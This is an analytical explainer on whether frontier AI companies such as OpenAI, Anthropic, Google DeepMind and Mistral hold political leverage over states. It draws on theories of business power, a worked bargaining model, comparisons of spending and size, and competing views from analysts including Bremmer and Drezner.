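# Frontier AI companies and their political leverage over states

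## What does it mean for a company to have leverage over a state?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French firm Mistral. Political scientists class them as nonstate actors, which are organisations that affect international politics without being a state or part of one. Churches, charities and oil companies are also nonstate actors, and their lobbying of ministers is considered normal.

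In June 2026 the chief executives of frontier AI companies joined the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, for a working lunch at Évian in the French Alps. Axios' *New global order* (2026) wrote that the heads of the American companies were "treated like heads of nation-states themselves", and the longer text reprinted in Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026) calls the companies "the equivalent of nation-states". *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls them "the sovereigns of artificial intelligence". Academics had made similar comparisons before the summit. Singh and Reuel's *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (2025) says that AI companies "begin to rival sovereign states", though it denies that a state must lose whatever a company gains.

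Such phrases conflate the claim that the companies resemble states with the claim that they can make states do things. A company can have that power without resembling a state. For example, the sole supplier of a vaccine may extract large concessions from a health ministry.

It is hard to test whether a company can make a state do something, because that requires knowing what the government would have done if the company had kept quiet or never existed. Journalists could not attend the Évian lunch, and participants' accounts of such meetings seldom settle the question. A chief executive has reason to look influential to investors and harmless to regulators, and few ministers will admit that they gave way.

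### A change that would not otherwise have happened

Political leverage is the ability to change what a state does by granting or withholding something it wants, or by harming its interests. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". *The Power of Business* (Fuchs and Lederer 2007) starts from this definition. Most of the difficulty in applying it is establishing what the state would otherwise have done. Access, size and agreement do not establish that a company has leverage, though they are commonly mistaken for it, because the state might have acted the same way without the company's influence.

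Access to a country's leaders gives a company a chance to ask for what it wants. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, met privately with many of the leaders at Évian and repeatedly heard that their countries wanted the AI companies as dependable partners. A government can say this sincerely without changing anything it does, and it can also use the meeting to make its own demands.

A company's size is only a rough guide to its leverage over a state, though people may use it because it is easier to measure. At the price of its share offering in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. Comparing that figure with a mid-sized country's output is a poor comparison even as arithmetic, because market value is a price put on all future profits, while national income covers one year. Fuchs and Lederer object on political grounds to such comparisons, which writers on multinational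 companies had made for years. They argue that the comparisons are at best "extremely rough and indirect measures" of political power because they leave out how money turns into decisions.

Agreement is the hardest of the three to tell from leverage. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Görgen writes that the labs "won the right" to police themselves. "Won" implies that the administration would otherwise have imposed something stricter. If it had no such intention, the companies got what they wanted without changing the administration's decision.

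Observers can also miss leverage that a company does have. A minister may drop a bill before anyone outside the ministry hears of it because she expects a company to object. The company then gets its way with no public sign of its influence.

### Three kinds of business power

Political scientists have long argued about how businesses influence governments. Fuchs and Lederer sort the answers into three kinds of power: instrumental, structural and discursive. Each kind leaves different evidence.

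Instrumental power is influence through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, campaign money and hiring former officials. Dahl's definition fits this kind of power best, because one actor works on another and an observer can in principle watch it happen. For example, Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), which took the claim from another outlet. Even if the claim is right, spending measures effort rather than influence, since a company may spend more because it is winning, because it is losing, or because its opponents have begun to spend.

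A company has structural power when a state depends on its investment, technology or services, even if the company does not lobby. Dahl himself helped bring this idea into the mainstream. In 1976 he and Charles Lindblom conceded that they had been wrong to treat business as one interest group among many. *Business, power, policy and politics* quotes their admission that they had overlooked "the distinctive privileged position of businessmen in politics". Lindblom developed the point into a theory the next year in *Politics and Markets*. Much of the recent literature starts from that book, according to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business*.

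Private owners decide where to invest, whom to hire and what to charge. A government needs the jobs and growth that follow from those decisions, so its officials consider how business will react before they act, even if no company makes a threat. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland interprets the dealings between Elon Musk and the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory, as an example of this leverage.

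Suppose a ministry relies on a foreign lab's AI model and has no adequate substitute. It will hesitate to fine that lab, even if the lab makes no threat. The remedy would be sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that a state can use without permission from another state or a foreign company, though Mint dismisses that prospect in the title of *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream*. But American policy decisions also increasingly determine who around the world can use the most advanced models, as Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) observed, so a foreign government may be courting a company for something that only the US government can grant.

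The British scholar Susan Strange used "structural power" in a wider sense. Fuchs and Lederer note that in 1988 she defined it as the ability to set the basic framework of the world economy, in which everyone else, including states, has to operate. Strange's powerful actor sets the market rules that Lindblom's businessman benefits from. By her standard, the control of access that Axios describes belongs largely to the United States.

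Structural power may not "leave a trace", as Fuchs and Lederer put it, because a company need not even voice the threat to take jobs elsewhere. That makes the theory suspiciously hard to refute. Later work has made it more specific by asking when business loses. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022), in *How does business power operate?*, point to the exit option, such as a lower-tax country to which a firm could move at low cost. This is an example of what bargaining theorists call an outside option, which is what a party can get if it makes no deal with the other. The better that option is, the stronger the party's position. They also cite Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, two American political scientists, for whom the prospect of lost investment works as a signal. It can put a subject on a government's agenda and rule some choices out, but business still has to lobby to influence which of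 the remaining choices officials make. Research on Latin American taxation supports this. Business there "does not always get its way", according to Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America*, and its success at blocking tax increases varied considerably.

Fuchs and Lederer extend the concept of structural power differently. They count self-regulation as an exercise of it, because a firm that writes its own rules decides what they cover before any official takes part. The White House commitment would qualify, but it would not show leverage in Dahl's sense without evidence of a stricter rule that the government gave up.

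Discursive power is influence over how a problem is framed and which solutions seem reasonable. Steven Lukes, its best-known theorist, argued in 1974 that the supreme exercise of power is to shape what other people want so that no conflict arises. An example from AI policy is the summer 2026 dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More than 30 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Microsoft, signed an open letter against restricting these models. They asked policymakers to distinguish distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, from the unlawful extraction of a competitor's model, and described distillation as "a widely used technique". Officials who accept this description would see distillation as routine engineering rather than theft. Anthropic did not sign, so the industry offered no single frame. Evidence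 of discursive power would have to show officials adopting the signatories' wording, and News Anyway reports none who did. Fuchs and Lederer add that discursive power is fragile because it works only while the audience trusts the speaker.

In practice, the three forms of power mix. A lobbyist who mentions jobs is using instrumental means to remind a minister of the company's structural power, and may be framing the issue as well. Babic and colleagues therefore give most weight to how much power policymakers believe a company has. Their test case is a 2018 Dutch plan to abolish a tax on dividends, which would have benefited several large multinationals. The government took up the plan, then dropped it before it came into force. Judging by the announcement alone would have suggested that business had won, while the statute book would not have shown that there was a contest at all.

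### The companies

The labs differ in who controls them, which matters for any claim about what "the companies" want.

Anthropic is an independent American firm that has been publicly listed since 19 November 2026. Its share offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got little say, because the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote and a body named the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the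 offer price. A large stake need not bring control, however, because strategic partners hold most of a class of shares that ordinarily carries no vote, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

OpenAI is also American and independent, has large outside investors, and was still unlisted in November 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, has signalled that it could go public in 2027 (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for companies that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. The form leaves management wide discretion. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements let the company largely decide for itself how to measure whether it benefits society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's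 benefit*, 2026). The pledge is therefore weak evidence about what either company will ask of a government.

Google DeepMind began as a start-up, DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and is now a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its head, Demis Hassabis, attends summits alongside Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but he does not run an independent company, and Alphabet has interests in advertising, search and cloud computing that the other labs do not share. When Google joined the open-weights letter, it was Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who announced it. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it profits from a rival of its own lab.

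Mistral, a French company led by chief executive Arthur Mensch, is much smaller than the other three. If European leaders listen to Mistral, its size is unlikely to be the reason, but its nationality may be.

### What a state has that these companies lack

None of the four has the basic powers of a state:

- A state makes law, which binds people who never agreed to it. A lab's terms of service bind its customers. Altman told the leaders at Évian that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States".
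- It can tax. Anthropic had to persuade investors to part with their $81.3 billion.
- It may lawfully use force: arrest people, seize property, fight wars. OpenAI has had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which makes it a supplier to an army.
- It governs territory. A lab's data centres stand on land that some government controls, and Anthropic warned its investors that political opposition to building them had become more organised.
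- Other states recognise it, and so it can conclude treaties and send ambassadors. The chief executives came to Évian as guests, and no rule obliges the next host to ask them back.

A company can hold some of these powers, as the British East India Company did. In a Bloomberg essay that appeared in Bulgarian as Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the business scholar Gautam Mukunda cites it as a warning about the ambitions of AI companies. Founded in 1600, the company came to mint coins, collect taxes, run courts and command some 260,000 soldiers, about twice the strength of the British army. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money. Yet Britain was able to nationalise it after the Indian rebellion of 1857 and take over its lands and army, and no AI lab has anything like its means of resistance.

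Leverage requires only that a state want something from a company, or fear a consequence, enough to change what it does. The labs' lack of some state powers therefore does not rule out leverage, although it is evidence against the claim that they are equivalent to nation-states.

### Three questions for every case

A claim that a company moved a government can be checked, as far as the record allows, by asking:

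1. What did the company want? The best evidence is a position it took before the outcome was known. Companies tend to welcome a decision once they can no longer prevent it.
2. What did the state do? A law, a contract, a withdrawn bill or an enforcement action counts. A warm statement does not, and neither does an announced plan that the government later abandons.
3. What would the state have done anyway? Nobody can observe this directly, but there are clues: what officials had promised before the company approached them, how they treated firms that did not ask, what comparable governments did without the same pressure, and whether a rival explanation, such as an election or a court ruling, accounts for the decision equally well. Where the clues run out, the claim of leverage remains unproven.

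## Why might AI companies gain weight comparable to a state's?

A government gives way to a company when it would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. Any leverage AI companies have over governments therefore depends on how much a government would lose by refusing them, compared with how much the companies would lose. A small bargaining model makes those losses explicit.

### A model of the bargain

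Suppose a state wants access to an AI firm's best model. Access is worth v to the state and costs the firm c to supply. In exchange, the state gives the firm p, which may be money or a policy concession, such as a lighter rule, valued in the same units. If the talks fail, the state's outside option is worth dS and the firm's is worth dF.

A deal leaves the government with v − p, which beats its fallback by v − p − dS. It leaves the company with p − c, which beats its fallback by p − c − dF. In the standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, equally skilled bargainers split the total gain evenly. Setting the two gains equal and solving for p gives:

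p = (v + c + dF − dS) / 2

In an invented example, access is worth 100 to the government and costs the lab 20. The lab could earn 10 by using its computers for somebody else, and the government has no other supplier, so its fallback is 0. The formula gives a price of 65.

Now a rival lab offers a model that would leave the government 50 better off than no deal. The first lab's price falls to 40, although its model is as good as before and costs the same to run. Then the government threatens to punish the first lab if it refuses a deal, for example by barring it from other public contracts, which would leave it with a loss of 30. The price falls to 20, which only covers the cost of supply. The lab still signs, because earning nothing is better than losing 30.

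| Situation | dS | dF | Price or concession p | Left for the state (v − p) | Left for the company (p − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, no rival | 0 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 45 |
| A rival model appears | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The state also threatens the lab | 50 | −30 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

Competition and coercion both weaken the company because the price depends on the gap between the two sides' fallbacks, meaning what each would get without a deal. A rival raises the state's fallback and a threat lowers the company's, and either change reduces the price by half its size.

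Threats are less dependable, though, because carrying one out usually hurts the state as well. If punishing the lab would also cost the government 40, the government's fallback drops from 50 to 10 and the price goes back up to 40. A threat therefore moves the price only to the extent that it would hurt the other side more than the side making it. The same is true when a lab threatens to withdraw its model.

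The bargaining model leaves out a good deal. In it, both sides know every number, whereas a real ministry has little idea what a new AI system will be worth, and the seller has reason to exaggerate. It covers a single meeting between one state and one firm, so it omits the lab's worry that a concession to one government will lead others to ask for the same. A third party may hold a veto, as the United States does over some exports. A law cannot be divided into units like money. A minister may also value an announcement before an election more than the public values the AI system, while the people who bear the cost of a lighter rule are not represented in the talks. Finally, the model treats each side's fallback as fixed, although in practice both sides spend years trying to change them.

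### What a state cannot build, or cannot get

The most obvious source of weight is a capability that a state needs and cannot produce. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal argues that the ability to develop new models lies mainly in the frontier labs, which makes them "indispensable partners for states". The state's need raises v, and its lack of a domestic substitute keeps dS low. A government in that position might approve a data centre or soften a liability rule when it otherwise would not.

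Most states would struggle to train a frontier model of their own. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, writes that training one may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, far more than most states own. For a rich state, however, the inability is partly a choice. SCSP (2024), a Washington research group, complained that federal spending on AI research fell far short of the $32 billion target that a national commission had set three years earlier. (Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired both bodies, so the complaint is not disinterested.) The president's request for fiscal 2025 included about $201.9 billion for research of all kinds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, and non-defence AI research made up less than 2% of it. The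 US government could pay for a better alternative to the companies' models if it made that a priority. Most other governments could not, so this gives the companies the most leverage over states with small budgets and the least over the United States, which has the most legal authority over the American labs.

Control over access can matter even to a state that does not plan to build its own AI. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. A finance minister drafting a digital tax would then have to weigh the expected revenue against the risk of losing access. Segal gives no case of a lab cutting off a state in this way.

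A lab that carried out a threat to cut off a state's access would lose that customer's money and frighten its other customers. According to Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (2026), the fear of relying too heavily on others has already led a growing number of countries to look for alternatives they trust and to support their own AI industries. Every cut-off would speed this up, giving other states better alternatives to the lab. Washington, rather than the lab, may decide whether a foreign customer keeps its access.

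### What regulators do not know

An official who wants to regulate a model has to know what it can do, and often only the company knows. OpenAI declined to disclose the size, hardware, training computation or data of GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Singh and Reuel argue that such secrecy makes it harder for any oversight body to hold a developer to account. Barnett worries that without reporting duties, a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

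In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI argue that sound security policy will depend on better information from the labs, much as nuclear deterrence depended on what physicists could explain to governments. But governments employed or funded most of those physicists, while today's AI experts work for the firms that the policy would bind.

A regulator who knows too little about AI may copy a company's draft because nobody in her office can write a better one, or drop a limit because she cannot rebut the claim that it is unworkable. Lawmakers now hear such claims more often. Industry's share of the witnesses they call on AI has risen from 13% to 37%, while academia's has fallen to 15%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). But testifying gives companies access,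 not necessarily influence, and lawmakers also summon them to question them in public.

A state can recover this advantage more easily than most. It can legally require companies to disclose information. Barnett proposes mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly resident inspectors like those of the American nuclear regulator. A state can also hire people who know how to test a model. Britain did this with its AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff ran much of the research on AI persuasion described below.

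### Where the companies build

Lindblom's point that governments depend on private investment applies to data centres because the sums are large and companies can usually choose among several countries. According to Stanford HAI, in 2025 Google announced $6.4 billion of cloud infrastructure for Germany, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion to India, and Amazon promised India more than $35 billion by 2030, with a target of a million jobs. A government competing for such a project might offer a tax break or delay a rule. Singh and Reuel suggest that Singapore may now depend so heavily on the technology industry, which they put at 17.7% of national output in 2024, that the mere prospect of companies relocating deters strict oversight. They don't identify a rule that Singapore gave up.

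Those three investors are cloud companies, and only Google owns one of the labs discussed here. OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing from Oracle. When a lab that rents computing hints that it may go elsewhere, other companies own some of the data centers it is offering to move.

The investor's position also weakens with time. Before construction, the investor can choose among countries, but afterwards it owns a very expensive facility that it cannot move. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain, an idea they developed for mines and oilfields. Data centres also depend on electricity. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres will use around 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the earlier level, and point out that a state can threaten to cut firms off from the grid. A company that plans to keep expanding can still withhold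 its next data centre.

### Inside ministries and armed forces

A ministry that has rebuilt its work around an AI model would be worse off losing it than if it had never adopted it. In the model above, this puts the state's fallback below zero. If losing access would leave the government 30 worse off than before it adopted the AI, and it has no rival supplier, the price rises from 65 to 80. Barnett makes the same argument about restraining AI in general, saying that limiting it does more visible harm as the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on it.

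Armed forces have reasons to accept that risk. Troops in Ukraine made heavy use of cheap drones and the Starlink satellite network, and many planners learned from the war that success depends on commercial technology as well as on arms makers, according to Chatham House. Starlink is a communications service, so it is a precedent for AI only in that an army came to need something a private firm controlled.

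A state can buy a model without depending on it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the forces absorb it, and compared an institution that cannot do so to a man sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Until an institution can absorb AI, v is much smaller than the marketing implies. Even dependence did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk while, by Segal's account, American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

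Government spending on AI has also been modest. The United States awarded a total of about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. That suggests the government depends on AI companies only to a limited extent. It also means that most AI companies could afford to lose the government as a customer, which helps them in negotiations.

### Direct reach to the public

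The labs deal with a state's citizens every day without going through the state. About one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, according to Pruet and colleagues. Stanford HAI puts "population-level adoption" much higher, at close to 53%, but also ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. If only 23 countries exceed 28.3%, then 53% cannot be a world average on the same measure, and the lower estimate is safer.

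Governments can find it harder to restrict AI companies when voters value their products. Stanford HAI estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. Banning all generative AI would take that value away from voters, but banning one lab's products would take away much less, because most of its users could switch to another lab.

A company might also use its product to change what people think. The strongest evidence that this could work is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a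 model about a nonpolitical topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, talking to canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.

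The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell true claims from false ones.

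Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points could still decide a close referendum if it reached enough voters. But reaching them is difficult, because the study paid its participants to sit through 15 minutes of political argument, and few people do that unpaid.

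Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways such a tool could concentrate power. Campaigns and corporations with the best access could out-argue their rivals, which would give power to the labs' customers. Or the labs could decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give the labs power of their own even if every campaign had equal access. The study used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so a campaign that one lab turned away could try the other three. The second danger is therefore greatest if the labs all favor the same positions or one of them dominates the market.

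Nobody in these experiments was trying to change a government's decision. Barnett mentions one documented case outside the laboratory, in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. If the report is right, a company was willing to try, but that doesn't show whether the site influenced any reader or official.

### Comparing sizes properly

A company's revenue and a country's gross domestic product (GDP) measure different things, though writers often compare them to rank technology companies among countries. GDP is the sum of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms to produce the goods and services it sells.

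Suppose a lab sells households $60 billion of AI services in a year. It pays a cloud company $45 billion for computing, and the cloud company pays a power supplier $10 billion for electricity. For simplicity, the power supplier buys nothing. The three firms' revenues add up to $115 billion, but they contribute only $60 billion to GDP: $15 billion from the lab, $35 billion from the cloud company and $10 billion from the power supplier. The lab is therefore comparable to a $15 billion economy, though its revenue is four times that. Because labs buy so much computing, comparing their revenue with a country's GDP is likely to overstate their size by a large margin.

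The companies' revenue has grown very quickly. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at over $20 billion in 2025. By late September 2026 it was near $70 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relied on a single unnamed source. Neither company had earned that much over any twelve months.

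Capital spending figures are firmer because listed companies publish their plans. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of this spending is for AI, and much of it buys computers that labs will rent.

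Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington "invested" in non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. The ratio is about 33 to 1, but both figures need correcting.

The first number, $3,316.1 million, is what agencies requested, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing. A later count, in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), uses the money Congress approved. It estimates $2,357.4 million for core AI research in 2025 and $1,833.9 million for AI work inside other programmes, about $4.2 billion in total, including military research. Subtracting the entries for the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA leaves about $3.3 billion, so Segal's figure is roughly right but mislabelled. The request for 2026, including military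 research, was lower, at $2.8 billion.

A bigger problem with the $109 billion figure is that it measures investment, not research. In Stanford HAI's data, "private investment" means venture capital and private equity going into AI companies of every kind, which may spend it on chips, salaries or advertising over several years. The figure also excludes whatever Google pays for from its own profits. By the same measure, the American total reached $285.9 billion in 2025, so private money is growing faster than federal research funding. But these figures don't show how much more research the private sector does.

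Segal also quotes the OpenAI paper's suggestion that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. This compares the combined spending of competing companies with the budget of one state at a time. The line between public and private money is also less clear outside the United States. In China, state-guided funds had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Still, the scale of spending helps explain why a government would struggle to catch up with the labs. How much a government would concede to a particular lab depends on its alternatives.

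### How replaceable is any one company?

At least five American companies build models at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the top score, 58, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. A ministry in a dispute with Anthropic could therefore buy a model nearly as good from another of these companies.

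It could also do without an American supplier. The best open-weight model on that index was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46.3 by the company's own account (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). It trailed the leader by about 12 points and GPT-6 Astra by about 7. Two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were within about two points of it. Index points do not convert neatly into months of delay or into usefulness for a tax office. Quartz reported that, on a different measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models, open or closed, was 2.7 percentage points in March 2026 and had closed and reopened repeatedly since early 2025.

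Open weights improve a state's fallback (dS) in a way that another vendor cannot, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Running a model is also far easier than training one. Barnett notes that a model which took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. The drawback is that the strongest open models come from China. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that works on defence, urges the US government to assess the security risks of Chinese models and help expand the supply of American open ones. A US ally's defence ministry may rule out a Chinese model however well it scores, which lowers dS again.

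How much a lab can ask of a government depends on the task. Several suppliers can draft letters and summarise files, so a government that needs only that should concede very little to any of them. If only the newest model can do a task, such as finding flaws in software before an enemy does, a lead of a few months may be worth a great deal, and the lab with that lead can ask for more until a rival catches up.

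Competition among labs also protects a government only where the labs want different things. They will undercut one another on price, but if they all want the same law weakened, the government can't escape that pressure by switching suppliers. The industry as a whole can therefore have more leverage than any single lab. CNAS asks for antitrust guidance that would define acceptable concentration in AI markets and specify when AI companies may coordinate on safety. Regulators would have to distinguish an agreement to withhold a dangerous product from an agreement to withhold a useful one until a government gives way, since both would leave the state without an alternative supplier.

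## Do analysts agree that power is passing from states to AI companies?

Analysts disagree. Some see technology companies as independent powers, while others see them as tools of the states they operate from. Still others find that states and companies strengthen each other as often as they compete. A fourth group argues that researchers should study the few rich owners who make the important decisions, rather than the companies. Most of these analysts based their views on social networks, cloud services and satellites, so applying those views to a company whose main product is an AI model takes some care.

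### Companies as powers in their own right

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made this case in a 2021 essay, "The Technopolar Moment". "Technopolar" is his word for a world order shaped by technology companies as well as states. His summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, dates the older order to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which made territory the basis of sovereignty, and describes the companies' territory as digital. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the big platforms shut out Donald Trump, who was still president, without any official telling them to. Bremmer saw such private decisions as a reason to think of the biggest firms "as similar to states".

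The essay described three possible futures. States might reassert their authority, leaving a fragmented internet in which companies served their home governments. Companies might take control of digital space from governments and operate globally. Or states might lose their dominance entirely, and a technological elite would provide the public goods that governments once did.

AI seemed to strengthen the argument that power is passing from states to technology companies. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) pointed out that outside China a few specialist companies decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where, and that only these companies understand most of what they are building. The EU had needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technology, and AI moves faster. They predicted that for the next few years a handful of private businesses would largely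 set the course of AI, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington did.

They concluded that companies should attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, though without the full rights of states. One of them, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, was then running another AI developer, Inflection AI, so he was recommending a role for his own firm. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise alone, because a government can question the people who understand a technology without making them parties to a treaty.

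Drezner called the comparison of technology companies with states "bonkers" in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, written soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Washington had just restricted semiconductor sales to China despite the losses to Apple and Intel. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had to stay on good terms with regulators in Washington and Brussels. Political scientists had learned from Lindblom that the state depends on business, but Drezner argues that business often depends on the state. *Is Big Tech its own country?*, in The Week, draws on an American magazine that made the simpler point that governments can break up companies, which no company has so far done to a government.

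In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) conceded part of this. None of his three futures had quite arrived. China's government had taken complete control of its technology sector, while in the United States technology companies and their owners increasingly shaped national policy, and most other countries were under pressure to side with one or the other. In 2021 he had described techno-utopians, such as Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, as hoping to make the state obsolete. By 2025 he thought they wanted to take it over, partly because AI, aerospace and other advanced technologies cannot grow without government backing. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office for cutting federal spending. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer argues that the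 question now is whether open societies can survive the fusion of state and corporate power.

This answers Drezner but weakens the original thesis. That owners want to capture the American state is evidence that the state still matters, since they would have little reason to seek control of an institution that had lost its power. Bremmer also observes that foreign governments hesitate to discipline American technology firms partly because Washington might retaliate. That leverage belongs to the United States, and a company could lose it by falling out with the president.

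Bremmer's best example of a company's leverage over a state is Starlink, which Musk's company SpaceX used to keep Ukraine online after the Russian invasion in 2022. Kyiv later asked Musk to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval targets. Musk refused and the Pentagon could not change his mind, so the attack did not go ahead.

Accounts of the episode differ, though. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays on technology billionaires, one contributor writes that Musk disabled access to the satellites, which would be more serious than declining to extend coverage. Another quotes a Pentagon official who complained that nobody could hold Musk in breach of contract. SpaceX had at first provided the service for free, so part of the lesson may be that governments should pay for what they depend on and put the terms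 in writing.

### States in charge

In 2019, the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states use economic networks as weapons, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Bank messages, data and components tend to pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic or shut an opponent out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the hub for messages between the world's banks, had to disconnect Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

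Singh and Reuel cite the same concept to describe the opposite danger, that states become vulnerable when transnational companies control core platforms. A hub gives power both to its owner and to the government that can command the owner. Analysts disagree about which of them decides when the two conflict.

In AI, advanced chips are the clearest example of such a hub. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, treats American export controls on them as proof that Washington can still limit who develops frontier models. He adds that this power depends on who holds office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the trained parameters of certain closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips.

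China is the clearest example of a state controlling its technology companies. In 2020 the Communist Party cracked down on Jack Ma of Alibaba, whom officials thought too powerful and independent. Bremmer writes that even the largest Chinese technology firms now "serve at the pleasure of President Xi Jinping". Drezner cites a TikTok insider who told the *Washington Post* that the Chinese government would rather see the company die than let an American firm buy it. It is harder to judge whether a state without one-party rule could exert the same control. American companies, for example, can sue their government and sometimes win.

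*The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), published by ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, argues that the difference shrinks when national security is at stake. In regulatory capture, companies normally bend the state to their interests, but the article describes the state capturing companies whose technology has become critical. Its main example is the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused two military uses of its model. The article predicts that development will most likely stay private in name while governments control how the technology serves them. It also cites Pax Silica as an example of the same logic abroad. This December 2025 agreement between the United States and several allies ties access to chips, computing power and frontier models to political alignment.

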